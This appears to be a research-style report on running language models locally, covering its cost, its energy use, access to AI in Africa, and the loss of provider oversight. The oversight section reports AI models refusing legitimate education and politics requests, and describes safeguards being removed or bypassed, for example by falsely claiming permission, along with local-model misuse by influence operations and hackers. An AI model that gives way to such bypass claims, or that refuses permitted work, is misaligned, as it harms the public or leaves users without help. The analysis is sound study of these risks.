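At the small model's price, $165 buys about 110 million hosted tokens a day, while the machine can generate at most 21 million. The hosted bill also includes input tokens, but even with four input tokens for every output token, the machine's daily total would be slightly under 110 million. A business that needs only a 3B model and is free to send its data elsewhere will therefore usually do better to rent one.

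The host has the same hardware costs but can spread them over many customers and run larger batches. A company with unpredictable traffic would have to buy enough machines for its busiest hour and leave some idle the rest of the day.

### How AI made the Raspberry Pi more expensive

The 8 GB Pi 5 cost $80 until the end of November 2025. At that price, a Pi running continuously would have cost about $0.00005 per exchange, slightly less than the small hosted model. Higher memory prices have since more than doubled the price of the board.

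| Date | 8 GB Pi 5 | 16 GB Pi 5 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $80 | $120 |
| December 2025 | $95 | $145 |
| February 2026 | $125 | $205 |
| April 2026 | $175 | $305 |
| 2 November 2026 | $175 | $385 |

The 8 GB board still officially costs $175. Upton raised only the price of the 2 GB boards in October, and the November increase applied to 16 GB products. Gemma 4 E2B fits easily in 8 GB, so the 16 GB version, which costs $210 more, has no benefit for running it.

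Raspberry Pi attributes its price rises to the cost of memory. In December 2025 it attributed that cost to competition from the construction of AI infrastructure. *More memory-driven price rises* (2026) repeated this explanation in February and added that some parts had more than doubled in price within a quarter. In the announcement of 2 November, Upton cites the rising cost of memory, a lack of alternative suppliers for 16 GB chips and shortages of other components, but does not mention AI.

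Data-centre AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is much faster than the LPDDR memory in phones and Raspberry Pis. Raspberry Pi's *$5–$10 price increases for some 4GB and 8GB products* explains that the two types compete for space in the same factories. Making more memory for AI chips therefore leaves less capacity for LPDDR. Small buyers have little power to secure supplies. Sneddon (2026), in *Raspberry Pi 5 price goes up another $80*, reports that Pine64, which makes inexpensive Linux devices, stopped producing them altogether this year because of component costs.

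Raspberry Pi promises to reverse the increases when memory becomes cheaper, but it's unclear when that will be. Sneddon mentions industry forecasts that put it as late as the mid-2030s, and James also warns that the increases may not reverse soon. Someone who can wait may get a much cheaper board, but it would be unwise to plan a project around the old prices.

### Energy per token

A Raspberry Pi draws about 10 W and a data-centre GPU hundreds of watts, yet the Pi can use more energy for each token. What matters is how much power a machine draws in relation to its speed:

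**energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second**

At 10 W and 9 tokens per second, the Pi uses 1.1 joules (J) per token. If a GPU and its share of the server draw 1,000 W and generate 100 tokens per second for a single user, each token takes 10 J, nine times as much as on the Pi. But if the same GPU batches requests from 100 users and generates 60 tokens per second for each user, it produces 6,000 tokens per second in total and uses only 0.17 J per token, less than a sixth of what the Pi uses.

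Phones do much better than the Pi because their chips are newer and more efficient, and they write faster.

| System | Model | Energy per million tokens | What the figure leaves out or blurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 15, CPU | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.03 kWh | Screen, other parts of the phone, charging losses, prefill |
| iPhone 16 Pro, GPU | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.04 kWh | Charging losses; battery readings are in whole percentage points |
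| Data-centre GPU, 100 users | A model of about 7B | 0.05 kWh | Cooling, network and idle servers; an illustration, not a measurement |
| Raspberry Pi 5 (Islam and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.14 kWh | Probably counts prompt tokens as well as written ones |
| M5Stack LLM module (Renney and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.16 kWh | Waiting between questions |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H (Renney and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.24 kWh | Waiting between questions |
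| Raspberry Pi 5 | Gemma 4 E2B | 0.31 kWh | Prefill and waiting; assumes 10 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super, GPU (Renney and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.33 kWh | Waiting; the board ran well below the speed others have measured |

By these figures, a phone uses about as much energy per token as a busy server, although the server in the example runs a larger model. The boards use several times as much as the phones. None of the figures includes the energy used to make the devices, which matters most for a board bought for local inference and rarely used.

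Islam and colleagues report up to 579 tokens per second for Llama 3.2 1B on the Jetson's GPU. That is several times the decode speed the board's memory bandwidth allows, so the count almost certainly includes prompt tokens. Since prompt tokens take much less energy than generated ones, their results understate the energy needed to generate text. Their largest model, the 3.8B Phi-3 Mini, needed up to 0.58 kWh per million tokens on the Pi. They also give the boards' power as about 0.002 W, but the figures are in watt-hours per second, and 0.00228 Wh/s is about 8 W.

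Renney and colleagues measured 7 to 21 kWh per million tokens on the Pi's own processor, depending on the model. These figures result from the implausibly low speeds they reported, so they are not a reliable basis for comparing the Pi with a server.

*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much energy batching saves on servers with four H100 GPUs each. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 1,024 requests cut energy per token to between a half and a third of its initial level. Most of the drop came before the batch size reached 256, when many of the GPUs were still less than half busy. The saving compared with a single request must be larger, but the paper didn't test batches smaller than 32.

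In the same tests, Llama 3 70B had 70 times as many weights as the 1B version but used only 7.3 times as much energy per token. Energy therefore rose more slowly than the number of weights, although Niu and colleagues write that it rises faster. Replacing a hosted 70B model with a local 1B model thus saves much less energy than the difference in size implies, and on an inefficient board it may save none.

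Long prompts increase energy use on servers too. When prompts grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 5,000 and 10,000, energy per token for the 70B model roughly tripled. Storing the weights of a 405B model in 8 bits instead of 16 cut energy use by about 30%. A host that uses large batches, compressed weights and short prompts may therefore need much less energy than another host running the same model.

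Comparing energy use per question can mislead even more. Islam and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT query. The Pi uses about 0.11 Wh for the exchange in the cost example, so it appears 27 times as efficient. But the estimate dates from ChatGPT's early days, doesn't specify the answer's length and is for a far larger model.

### What EnerInfer measured

*EnerInfer*, by researchers at Huawei and two universities, compares running a model on a phone with sending the work to a server. In a text-polishing task, the phone drew more than 138% as much power when it ran the model itself as when it used the server. Most of the extra power went to the NPU and the memory.

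The comparison covers only the drain on the phone's battery, which is what matters to a user far from a charger. It leaves out the energy used by the server and by the network outside the phone, so it doesn't show that the cloud uses less energy overall. It also compares average power rather than energy for the whole task, and a phone that draws more power for a shorter time may use no more energy.

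The researchers found that the phone was wasting much of this energy. By default, it ran the NPU and memory at their highest frequencies, which produced text faster than most people can read. Higher frequencies need a higher voltage, so power rises faster than speed. Running Qwen2 1.5B 20% slower made the NPU and memory 40% more efficient. In the text-polishing task, lower frequencies cut the power of these parts by 44%, and the phone still wrote more than 10 tokens per second. If these parts accounted for nearly all the extra power needed to run the model locally, the phone would still draw about a fifth more at the lower frequencies than when it uses a server.

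The gains were smaller on cheaper hardware and for the device as a whole. With a target of at least 5 tokens per second, the NPU and memory became 50 to 65% more efficient on a high-end phone, but only 26 to 27% on a mid-range one. In complete tasks on phones and a laptop, total energy use fell by 4 to 11%. The screen and other parts also use energy, and about half of each task consisted of displaying the text after the model had finished.

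### Who pays when computing moves to the user's device

An app maker can save money by running a model on its users' phones. Suppose an app has 100,000 daily users, who each make five requests a day with 1,024 input tokens and 256 output tokens per request. The maker would pay about $12,000 a year for the small hosted model, or about $420,000 for the stronger one. If a model on the phones can do the work, the maker avoids this bill. It still has to test the model on many different phones, and may need a hosted version for those with too little memory.

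Compared with using the small hosted model, moving the model to phones mainly shifts the cost of computing from the company to its users. At the iPhone's rate, five answers a day use 0.4% of a battery charge and cause about 14 cents of wear a year. No individual will notice this, but for 100,000 users it adds up to **about $14,000 a year**, slightly more than the company would have paid for the small hosted model. Running the model on phones does save money compared with the stronger model, but the answers are weaker.

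Users gain if the app becomes cheaper or drops its subscription, but the maker doesn't have to pass on the saving from local inference. Users can also spend more on hardware, because an app that needs several gigabytes of memory gives them a reason to buy a more expensive phone.

Sneddon reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "quite terrible" for people to keep scarce memory in their own computers to run open models. The cost calculations partly support his point. A Pi that generates text 1% of the time leaves its memory idle for the other 99%, while a server can share the same weights among hundreds of users. But other programs also use the memory in a phone or laptop, and most people would own that memory anyway. OpenAI also sells hosted models and competes with device makers for memory, so it benefits if people rent computing instead of buying it.

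## Does local inference widen access to AI?

Local inference can bring AI to people who own a fairly good phone but have a poor or expensive internet connection. It does little for the larger group without such a phone. It can also help clinics and firms that are not allowed to send their data elsewhere. Developers built several offline assistants for African clinics and schools in 2026, but the teams behind the best-documented ones have not yet run trials with patients, nurses or pupils.

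### Five barriers

| Barrier | What a local model removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No connection, or an expensive one | The need to be online for each question | Getting a file of several gigabytes, and a phone that can run it |
| No way to pay for a subscription | The fee and the need for a bank card | The cost of the phone and of charging it |
| A government or provider blocks the service | The server that someone could block | Finding a copy of the model; refusals its developer trained into it |
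| Data may not leave the clinic or firm | Sending data to a provider | Securing the device; often weaker answers |
| The provider changes or retires the model | The provider's control over the copy in use | Keeping the model and its information up to date |

The subscription is a smaller obstacle than it seems. At the prices in the cost comparison above, asking a small hosted model ten questions a day for three years costs about 70 cents, far less than a phone, so a charity or app maker can often pay on the user's behalf.

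Local inference widens access most convincingly for people who work with confidential data. In *Local AI Governance*, Sokhansanj (2025) notes that lawyers risk a security breach or even the loss of legal privilege if a cloud service records their prompts. Researchers have also used local models to remove patients' details from radiology reports. A law firm or hospital can buy a desktop computer and run a much better model than would fit on a phone.

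Sokhansanj also argues that local models free users from national censorship, foreign cloud providers and companies that raise prices or discontinue services. This holds for people who already have a copy of the model, but someone behind a national firewall may first have to get the file from another person, for example on a memory card.

### Most people who are offline lack a phone, not a signal

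About 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026 and about 2 billion do not, according to United Nations estimates in Pham (2026), *Two billion people remain offline despite global internet growth, says ITU*. GSMA, the association of mobile operators, counts 3.4 billion people who don't use mobile internet. Its figure is higher, probably because it only counts people as users if they go online on their own device.

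Of these 3.4 billion people, 3.1 billion live within reach of a mobile broadband network, but most of them don't own a phone that can go online. At the end of 2025, the cheapest such phones cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of their average monthly income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Running a model locally raises this barrier, because the phone needs more memory than it would to display a server's answers.

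However, living within reach of a network doesn't guarantee a usable connection. *Arapai* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% of people in rural Uganda use the internet and that many cannot afford regular data bundles. GSMA's *AI for smallholder farmers in Indonesia* describes field visits where poor rural connections kept AI farming tools from working properly, and it recommends adding offline functions and lightweight models. Local models could help most in these places.

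A person with an occasional connection may still be better off with a hosted model. A question and a 200-word answer take up one or two kilobytes of text. Even if an app uses 10 KB per exchange, downloading a 3.3 GB offline assistant would use as much data as 330,000 exchanges with a hosted one. Offline projects can avoid the download by copying the files from a USB drive or memory card, but somebody has to bring the drive or card.

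Hosted models also reach people on simple phones. NVIDIA's *AI Chatbot Delivers Multilingual Support to African Farmers* describes UlangiziAI, which the non-profit Opportunity International developed for farmers in Malawi. The farmers send text, voice notes or photographs over WhatsApp, and a model in Microsoft's cloud answers in English or Chichewa, the first language of about half the population. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) likewise promotes farming advice in local languages on basic smartphones, and "small AI" of this kind doesn't have to run on the phone.

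### Offline assistants in clinics and schools

Three papers from 2026 describe offline assistants in enough detail to judge them. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026) presents a maternal-health assistant from the Nigerian organisation HelpMum. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Walusimbi and colleagues (2026) describe Arapai, a mathematics tutor for Ugandan secondary schools.

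| | HelpMum | MAM-AI | Arapai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 2B |
| Device in the speed test | Samsung phone, 6 GB | OnePlus tablet, 16 GB | Laptop, 8 GB |
| Time for a full answer | 14 s | 43 s | 3 s |
| Who assessed it | Clinicians | Other language models | Exhibition visitors, informally |
| Trial with intended users | None | Planned, but funding came late | Planned |

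HelpMum's assistant has the best evidence of the three. Clinicians accepted 147 of its 150 answers to questions that HelpMum's own doctors had written. But two of the three reviewers gave average scores of 3.97 out of 4, while the third gave 2.63. The speed figure comes from only nine requests. The app didn't search its medical reference material for any of them, and doing so would have lengthened the wait.

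Ren's speeds are also higher than a clinic in Zanzibar should expect. The tablet has a flagship chip, and Ren estimates that the cheaper devices nurses are likely to use would be about half as fast. The test also used an earlier version of the instructions, with which the model answered about a third of the questions with a short reply telling the user to see a doctor. New instructions reduced this to 3%, but the answers are now longer and take more time.

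The choice of model matters for safety. Ren compared Gemma 4 E4B with Gemma 3n E4B, an older model of similar size that gave more helpful answers. On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, a language model acting as judge rated 4, 11 and 15 of Gemma 3n's answers as dangerous under three sets of instructions. For Gemma 4, the counts were 0, 1 and 0. Ren chose Gemma 4 because of these ratings, which clinicians have not yet checked.

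Searching for reference text did little to improve answers. Okenla and colleagues compared answers to 74 questions with and without passages from HelpMum's reference material. The passages improved 11 answers, made 4 worse and left 52 about the same. The other 7 were rated lower with the passages, for unclear reasons. In Ren's tests, the search usually found relevant guidelines, but the small model made poor use of them. Ren kept the feature mainly because it lets a nurse check the source of an answer.

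Arapai relies less on its model, which only writes explanations and feedback. An ordinary program checks the pupils' solutions, because a small model might approve a wrong one. The prototype covers quadratic equations, one of about 14 units in the syllabus. A speed of 150 tokens in 3.2 seconds is doubtful, because the laptop would have to read the 1.1 GB model 47 times a second, or about 52 GB/s. Laptops of that generation can read at most about 40 GB/s, so the explanations were probably shorter than 150 tokens.

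An offline assistant can still send data off the phone. HelpMum's app stores records of conversations and sends them to a server when the phone reconnects. For a clinic that isn't allowed to share patients' data, this would defeat the purpose of running the model locally.

Other projects are still at the announcement stage. ICTworks' *Offline, Local and Cited* (2026) describes a child-health assistant for African parents, which the developer started after searching for reliable advice when their son was ill. In *Speaks Your Language, No Internet Needed*, VoxNexus promises offline speech recognition and translation on affordable phones in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and many other languages. The company demonstrated its software in Spanish and English at the launch of a flagship phone chip in Madrid.

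Offline tools and language models have been tested in the field separately. Ren cites a randomised trial in Ethiopia in which an offline app with fixed texts and videos more than doubled birth attendants' skills in treating severe bleeding after birth. In Kenya, a hosted language model reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of clinic visits. Neither result applies directly to an offline language model, which makes mistakes that a fixed text doesn't and is weaker than a large hosted model.

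### How much memory do cheap phones have?

A phone needs about 6 GB of memory to run an assistant like HelpMum's. Ren calculates a minimum of 4 GB for Gemma 4 E2B and 6 GB for E4B, but recommends 6 GB and 8 GB respectively. The 4 GB minimum is probably too low, because when Okenla and colleagues tried to run E2B on a simulated Android phone with 4 GB, the system shut the model down while it was loading.

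Using a smaller model doesn't easily solve the problem. Qwen3.5 0.8B loaded on the same simulated phone but didn't finish its first answer with reference text within ten minutes. On a simulated phone with more memory, it was faster than Gemma but much worse at keeping track of a conversation, scoring 2.2 out of 4 compared with Gemma's 3.9. An assistant that forgets how many weeks pregnant a woman is could give her the wrong advice.

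New low-end phones may have just enough memory. A typical one has 6 GB of memory and 128 GB of storage, according to Counterpoint analysts quoted in Briefly's *Counterpoint warns of rising retail prices for smartphones in 2026*. That is ample storage for MAM-AI, whose files take up 3.3 GB with E2B and 4.3 GB with E4B.

Many Africans buy cheaper phones than this. *Africa's low-cost smartphone market comes under pressure as memory costs surge* (Le360, 2026) cites figures from the market researcher Omdia showing that phones under $100 made up 30% of shipments to Africa in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 1 to 8% in other regions. Shipments of these phones fell by 34% in a year, while the whole African market fell by 7%, so phones under $100 must have made up about 42% of shipments a year earlier.

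There is little public data on the memory of phones already in use, so this estimate is rough. Only 24% of Africa's population owned a smartphone in 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. If 30 to 42% of those phones cost less than $100, then **about 14 to 17% of Africans** own one that cost $100 or more. Some of these more expensive phones will have less than 6 GB of memory, so the share of Africans who could run Gemma 4 E2B is probably lower.

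Counts of phone owners leave out people who could use a local model on a shared device at a clinic or school. Some schools without internet access already use a Raspberry Pi to show pupils Khan Academy's lessons. A Raspberry Pi 5 could also run Gemma 4 E2B for pupils, but at 9 tokens per second it could serve only one or two at a time.

### Languages with little training text

Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba each have tens of millions of speakers, but far less training text is available in them than in English. Small models can store only a limited amount of what they learn, so they tend to handle rarer languages poorly, as they do rarer facts. Generating text in these languages can also be slower, because a model's vocabulary often splits their words into more tokens. If a sentence needs twice as many tokens as its English equivalent, the phone takes twice as long to write it, and the context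 window holds half as much conversation.

Language limits the usefulness of MAM-AI, an app for nurses in Zanzibar. The nurses speak Swahili, but the app's instructions, guidelines and tests are all in English. Ren withdrew an earlier version with instructions in both languages because nobody had tested whether its Swahili answers were safe. Gemma 4 is multilingual, so it could in principle read an English guideline and answer in Swahili, but how accurately it would do so is unknown.

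### Will access spread?

Paschal Donohoe of the World Bank argues that compact models that run on phones and work in local languages could speed up growth in developing countries, as Stan (2026) reports in *World Bank backs 'small AI' for developing countries*. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes open models that run on a personal computer as "accessible for billions of people". But those models need a gaming graphics card, and the models that phones can run are further behind the frontier.

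The best argument for optimism is that small models keep improving, so a 6 GB phone can become more useful over time as its owner installs newer ones. Paying in instalments may also let buyers afford phones with more memory. Le360 reports that phone sellers in Africa increasingly work with lenders and mobile operators, which can make phones at $120 to $150 affordable.

Expensive memory, however, is slowing the spread of better phones. Manufacturers are reducing specifications and dropping unprofitable cheap models, according to VnExpress' *Cheap smartphones may disappear as memory chip shortage drives global price surge*. Omdia expects no significant recovery in phone shipments before 2028, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global smartphone market shifts towards premium devices* (2026). Until then, small models are likely to improve faster than the cheap phones that would run them.

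Efforts to get more people online may favour hosted models. GSMA's *Pioneering affordable access in Africa* announces pilots of 4G smartphones in six countries, with a target price of about $40. These phones could connect to a service like UlangiziAI, but they would almost certainly have too little memory to run Gemma 4 E2B.

People who rely on local models will also get weaker answers. Ren tested models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Scores rose about fivefold from the 4B model in the app to a 30B model on a server, but improved little beyond that size. A clinic could therefore get much better answers from one well-equipped computer, without needing a frontier model.

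Developers who run models locally still depend on large companies. HelpMum, MAM-AI and Arapai all use Google's Gemma models. None of the three teams trained its own model, so their next upgrade depends on what Google or another large developer releases.

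## What oversight is lost when a model runs locally?

When an app like HelpMum's runs offline, Google, which developed the model inside it, cannot see what anyone asks or stop a particular person from using it, as a company hosting the model could. Local inference removes much of this oversight, and how much depends on who controls the software around the model. Researchers have documented a few cases of people misusing models they run themselves, mostly on servers or PCs, but the evidence is thin, partly because nobody is in a good position to collect it.

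### Which controls survive

A hosted provider receives every request, so it can link requests to an account, log them and screen them for misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean hacking group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. A provider can spot such a pattern more easily when it receives all the prompts. It can then refuse further requests, close the account and report the incident.

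| | Hosted model | Closed model built into a phone | Open-weight model in a company's product | Open-weight model run by an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | Yes, through the account | The maker may know the phone's owner, but usually not who asks what | If the product requires a login | No |
| Log and screen requests | Yes | The phone can screen them, but the maker sees only what the phone sends | If the company builds this in | Only if the user sets it up |
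| Refuse requests | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the model's training and the company's filters | Only through the model's training |
| Suspend a user | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes, but an offline copy may keep working | No |
| Correct a flawed model | At once, for everyone | Through a system update | Through an app update | Only if the user installs a new version |
| Report incidents | From its own logs | From complaints and any data the phone sends | From complaints and any data the product sends | Only if the user or a victim comes forward |

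A closed model built into a phone keeps most of its safeguards because the maker still controls it. That control also makes customers dependent on the maker. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), which Google commissioned, warns that customers may be unable to switch to another product while they wait for a security fix, and that one flaw can affect large numbers of identical devices.

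A company that builds an open-weight model into its product can take over the provider's oversight role. HelpMum's app, for example, uploads conversation records, which gives HelpMum some oversight but reduces its users' privacy. Corrections can take longer than with a hosted model. MAM-AI's developer rejected an older model as less safe. If nurses had already been using MAM-AI with that model, the app would have kept giving the same answers until somebody updated each device.

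When an individual runs an open-weight model, there is no company between them and the model. The only control left is the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, which people with the right skills can remove.

### The diagnosis in *Local AI Governance*

Sokhansanj argues that current approaches to AI safety assume, often without saying so, that models run in data centres under the control of an identifiable company. Companies rely on this assumption when they monitor use and fix weaknesses, and governments rely on it when they write rules for companies that a regulator can find. Neither approach works well for a model on a personal computer. The authorities would have to monitor the computer itself to learn whether someone was using the model to analyse confidential data or make deepfakes, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

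Sokhansanj also ran a small test in May 2025. Hosted models refused to write election disinformation, except for Mistral's chatbot, which refused for French elections but complied for American ones. Most of the models on Sokhansanj's laptop complied. But most of these local models, like the hosted ones, refused to write violent political content. The exception was a version of Qwen3 8B whose safeguards somebody had removed.

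Sokhansanj does not present this analysis as rigorous. It used only a few prompts, and many of the hosted models differed from the local ones, so it cannot show how much depends on where a model runs. Sokhansanj also acknowledges that local misuse is hard to trace and that most research covers closed models. The paper's account of the risks therefore draws mainly on evidence about AI in general.

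### How much computing a harmful campaign needs

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates whether people could run large harmful campaigns on ordinary hardware. Puri, who works at the research organisation RAND, looks at models with fewer than 30 billion weights, which include those that fit on phones but also many that need a powerful PC.

The first part of the study measures how quickly small models improve, using results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each date, Puri selected the models that exceeded a given average score on six tests and noted the size that a quarter of them fell below. For models scoring above 35%, this size shrank about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests, so a high score doesn't guarantee a useful model.

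Puri then simulated four campaigns based on real cases.

| Campaign | Real case | What Puri simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | About 65,000 tweets from 13,000 automated accounts about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts of 50–100 tokens |
| Fraudulent emails | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails of 100–500 tokens |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Scams reported in a 2023 survey | Spoken replies of 10–30 tokens within 1–2 seconds |
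| Fake nude images for extortion | DeepNude, an app from 2019 | About 100,000 images |

To find out how much work each text, image or recording takes, Puri ran several small models on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre GPU, and measured the arithmetic and the memory traffic. The speed a chip needs then follows from a simple division:

**required speed = total work for the campaign ÷ time available**

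Many details are uncertain, such as the length of a post or the size of the model, so Puri repeated the calculation with many random combinations of values. Puri then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for tasks the simulation leaves out, and divided the lower ones by ten to allow for more efficient software.

A single V100 or M2 Ultra, a chip for Apple's desktop computers, could cover much of the resulting range. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost only thousands of dollars on eBay, would cover the highest estimates for all four campaigns.

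These results rest on generous assumptions about the attackers. Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for each campaign, but concedes that nobody has fully proved this. The email case also assumes that the attackers already control the corporate accounts they need. The study counts only computing and leaves out the work of avoiding detection and collecting the money. Neither chip is comparable to those in small devices. The M2 Ultra, for example, has a memory bandwidth of 800 GB/s, 47 times that of a Raspberry Pi 5.

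Puri also reports that each of five legitimate workloads needs more computation than any of the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would block useful work too. The paper's figures only partly support this. The smallest simulated disinformation campaign, which generates 2.5 million tokens with a 2B model, needs about 10,000 trillion operations. Training a recommendation system takes at least 100 times as many, but transcribing a day's calls at a call centre takes less than the campaign, at 10 to 100 trillion.

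### What a Raspberry Pi can write in a day

At 9 tokens per second, the daily output of a Raspberry Pi 5 that never stops is:

**9 × 60 × 60 × 24 ≈ 780,000 tokens, or about 580,000 words**

The disinformation campaign in Puri consists of 2.5 to 10 million tokens. One Pi could write them in 3 to 13 days, or 4 to 15 days if each post also needs a prompt of 150 tokens. Puri allows 15 to 30 days for the campaign, so a single board would be fast enough. Writing the fraudulent emails would take between 8 hours and 16 days.

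A small model is therefore fast enough for spam, propaganda and simple fraud, and its text may be good enough too. Puri cites research in which open models with 7 billion weights were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. Sokhansanj cites a study in which older local models wrote election disinformation that was indistinguishable from human writing in more than half of cases.

But text was already very cheap. At the small hosted model's price of $0.05 per million tokens, all the posts in Puri's campaign and their prompts would cost **between $0.50 and $1.25**. A local model doesn't provide the other things the operators need, which are thousands of accounts that social media companies don't detect and an audience that believes the posts.

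Other misuses need faster hardware or a more capable model. In a live phone call, a Pi could generate only 9 to 18 tokens in the one or two seconds available to reply, even before counting the time needed to recognise and produce speech. Breaking into computer systems is usually a long task, and phone-sized models rarely finish such tasks.

A laboratory prototype of AI-run ransomware used about 23,000 tokens per run, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. A Pi could generate that many in 43 minutes, but the prototype used gpt-oss-20b, which is too large for an 8 GB board. A smaller model could write as much text, but that would not make up for getting a crucial step wrong.

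The most serious risks may come from other kinds of AI. Sokhansanj discusses a 7B model trained on genetic sequences that can run on a high-end desktop computer. As of mid-2025, Sokhansanj knew of no reports that anyone had used generative AI to create harmful biological or chemical material.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

The best-documented case is CopyCop, a Russian influence network that publishes fake news websites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 new sites between January and September 2025. It concludes that the network very likely rewrites news articles with models on its own servers, probably versions of Meta's 8B Llama 3 without their safeguards. The evidence includes a script using Ollama that was visible in a television interview with John Mark Dougan, the network's probable operator. Dougan had complained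 that Western models were biased against Russia's point of view.

CopyCop thus avoided the control of a hosted provider, but some of its published articles contained the model's replies to its operators, including a request for clarification. Recorded Future suggests that removing the safeguards may have made the models worse at following instructions. The AI-written articles mainly helped the sites look like real news outlets, while a Moscow organisation probably prepared the false stories aimed at particular politicians. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers, so CopyCop had far more resources than an individual running a model on a phone.

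In August 2026 the security company Genians reported that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had set up Ollama and two similar programs for running models locally. These let the group process documents without sending them to an outside AI service, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI*. Genians judged that the group was still building up its capabilities. Kimsuky had also collected software for connecting to commercial AI services.

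This case also shows that local use can leave evidence. Genians found Kimsuky's programs by examining the servers the group used for its attacks, although the security company ThreatDown writes that models run locally "leave nothing to monitor, log, intercept, or restrict". Investigators can find traces on a machine once they have access to it, but there is no provider to raise the alarm earlier.

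Some widely reported cases were not attacks, or did not involve a local model. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, the "first known AI-powered ransomware", but Infosecurity Magazine reported that ESET stressed it had not seen the malware in actual attacks. Two days later ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. In June 2025 Google identified a real operation in which Russian hackers used malware that sent requests to a language model, but through Hugging Face's hosted interface. Google also found that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its makers had bypassed.

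### Do criminals prefer local models?

The evidence on which models criminals generally use is mixed. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed prompt logs that hackers had left behind. The safeguards of hosted models gave little protection, and hackers could often get past them just by claiming to have permission for the task. One hacker gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to one without them, which completed the task. *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) reports that the hackers mostly used closed models. But the logs came from programs such as Claude Code and Gemini, so people who used only local models were unlikely to appear in them.

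BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on criminals' online forums and found that over 77% concerned ways around the restrictions of public models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that forum users of all skill levels are exploring models they can run themselves, to avoid moderation and bans and keep their activities private. ReliaQuest's *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (2026) describes a shift in preference towards open-weight models, which are weaker but more predictable. But an expert quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) says hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take more expertise and computing power.

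Interest in models without safeguards is high. In July 2026, ThreatDown found over 6,000 of them on Hugging Face, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. The download count doesn't measure how many people misused them, because one person or program can download a model many times, and novelists and security researchers also have reasons to want a model that refuses less.

### Local servers open to the internet

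Many people who run a model for themselves also leave it open to strangers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day search with Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries that anyone online could reach. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Some owners may have done this deliberately, while others probably didn't realise they had left out a password.

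A stranger can use such a server to write spam at the owner's expense. If the model has access to private documents or other software, the stranger may also be able to extract information or make the model take actions. About 48% of the servers advertised support for tool calling, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk. However, this only describes what the model and its runtime support, so it doesn't prove that the owner had connected any tools.

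The total also overstates how many servers are open at any one time. More than a third appeared in the scans only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. SentinelLABS found standard instructions to ignore safety rules on at least 201 servers, or about 0.1%, though its method could detect only some such instructions. Few of these machines are likely to be phones. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion weights, and about a third of the servers belonged to large cloud companies, which can still disconnect a customer. The researchers could not determine the type of network for almost a fifth of the servers, so warning their owners would be hard.

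Censys' *Ollama Drama* mentions only anecdotal cases of people misusing open servers, but leaving a server open also makes software flaws more dangerous. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* warned of a flaw that could leak private data from a server's memory. A corrected version of Ollama was available, but each owner had to install it. A hosted provider could have updated all its servers without asking its customers to do anything.

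### Privacy, research and added risk

A provider that can spot a criminal's prompts can also read those of a lawyer or a political activist. Sokhansanj argues that local models protect people from surveillance by companies and governments, and that hosted models often refuse legitimate requests about education or politics. Privacy is a strong argument for local inference but a weaker one for removing safeguards, since a closed model built into a phone can also keep prompts private. Users of a closed model have to trust its maker, though, whereas someone who runs an open-weight model with open-source software can inspect what the software sends. Privacy also depends on the owner's competence, as the open Ollama servers show.

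Independent research benefits more clearly. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ransomware 3.0* that they built the New York University prototype with open models partly because hosted providers block ransomware requests and suspend accounts. Researchers can also keep an exact copy of an open-weight model, so others can repeat their experiments even after its developer replaces it. A hosted provider could give trusted researchers special access, but it would then decide who may study its product.

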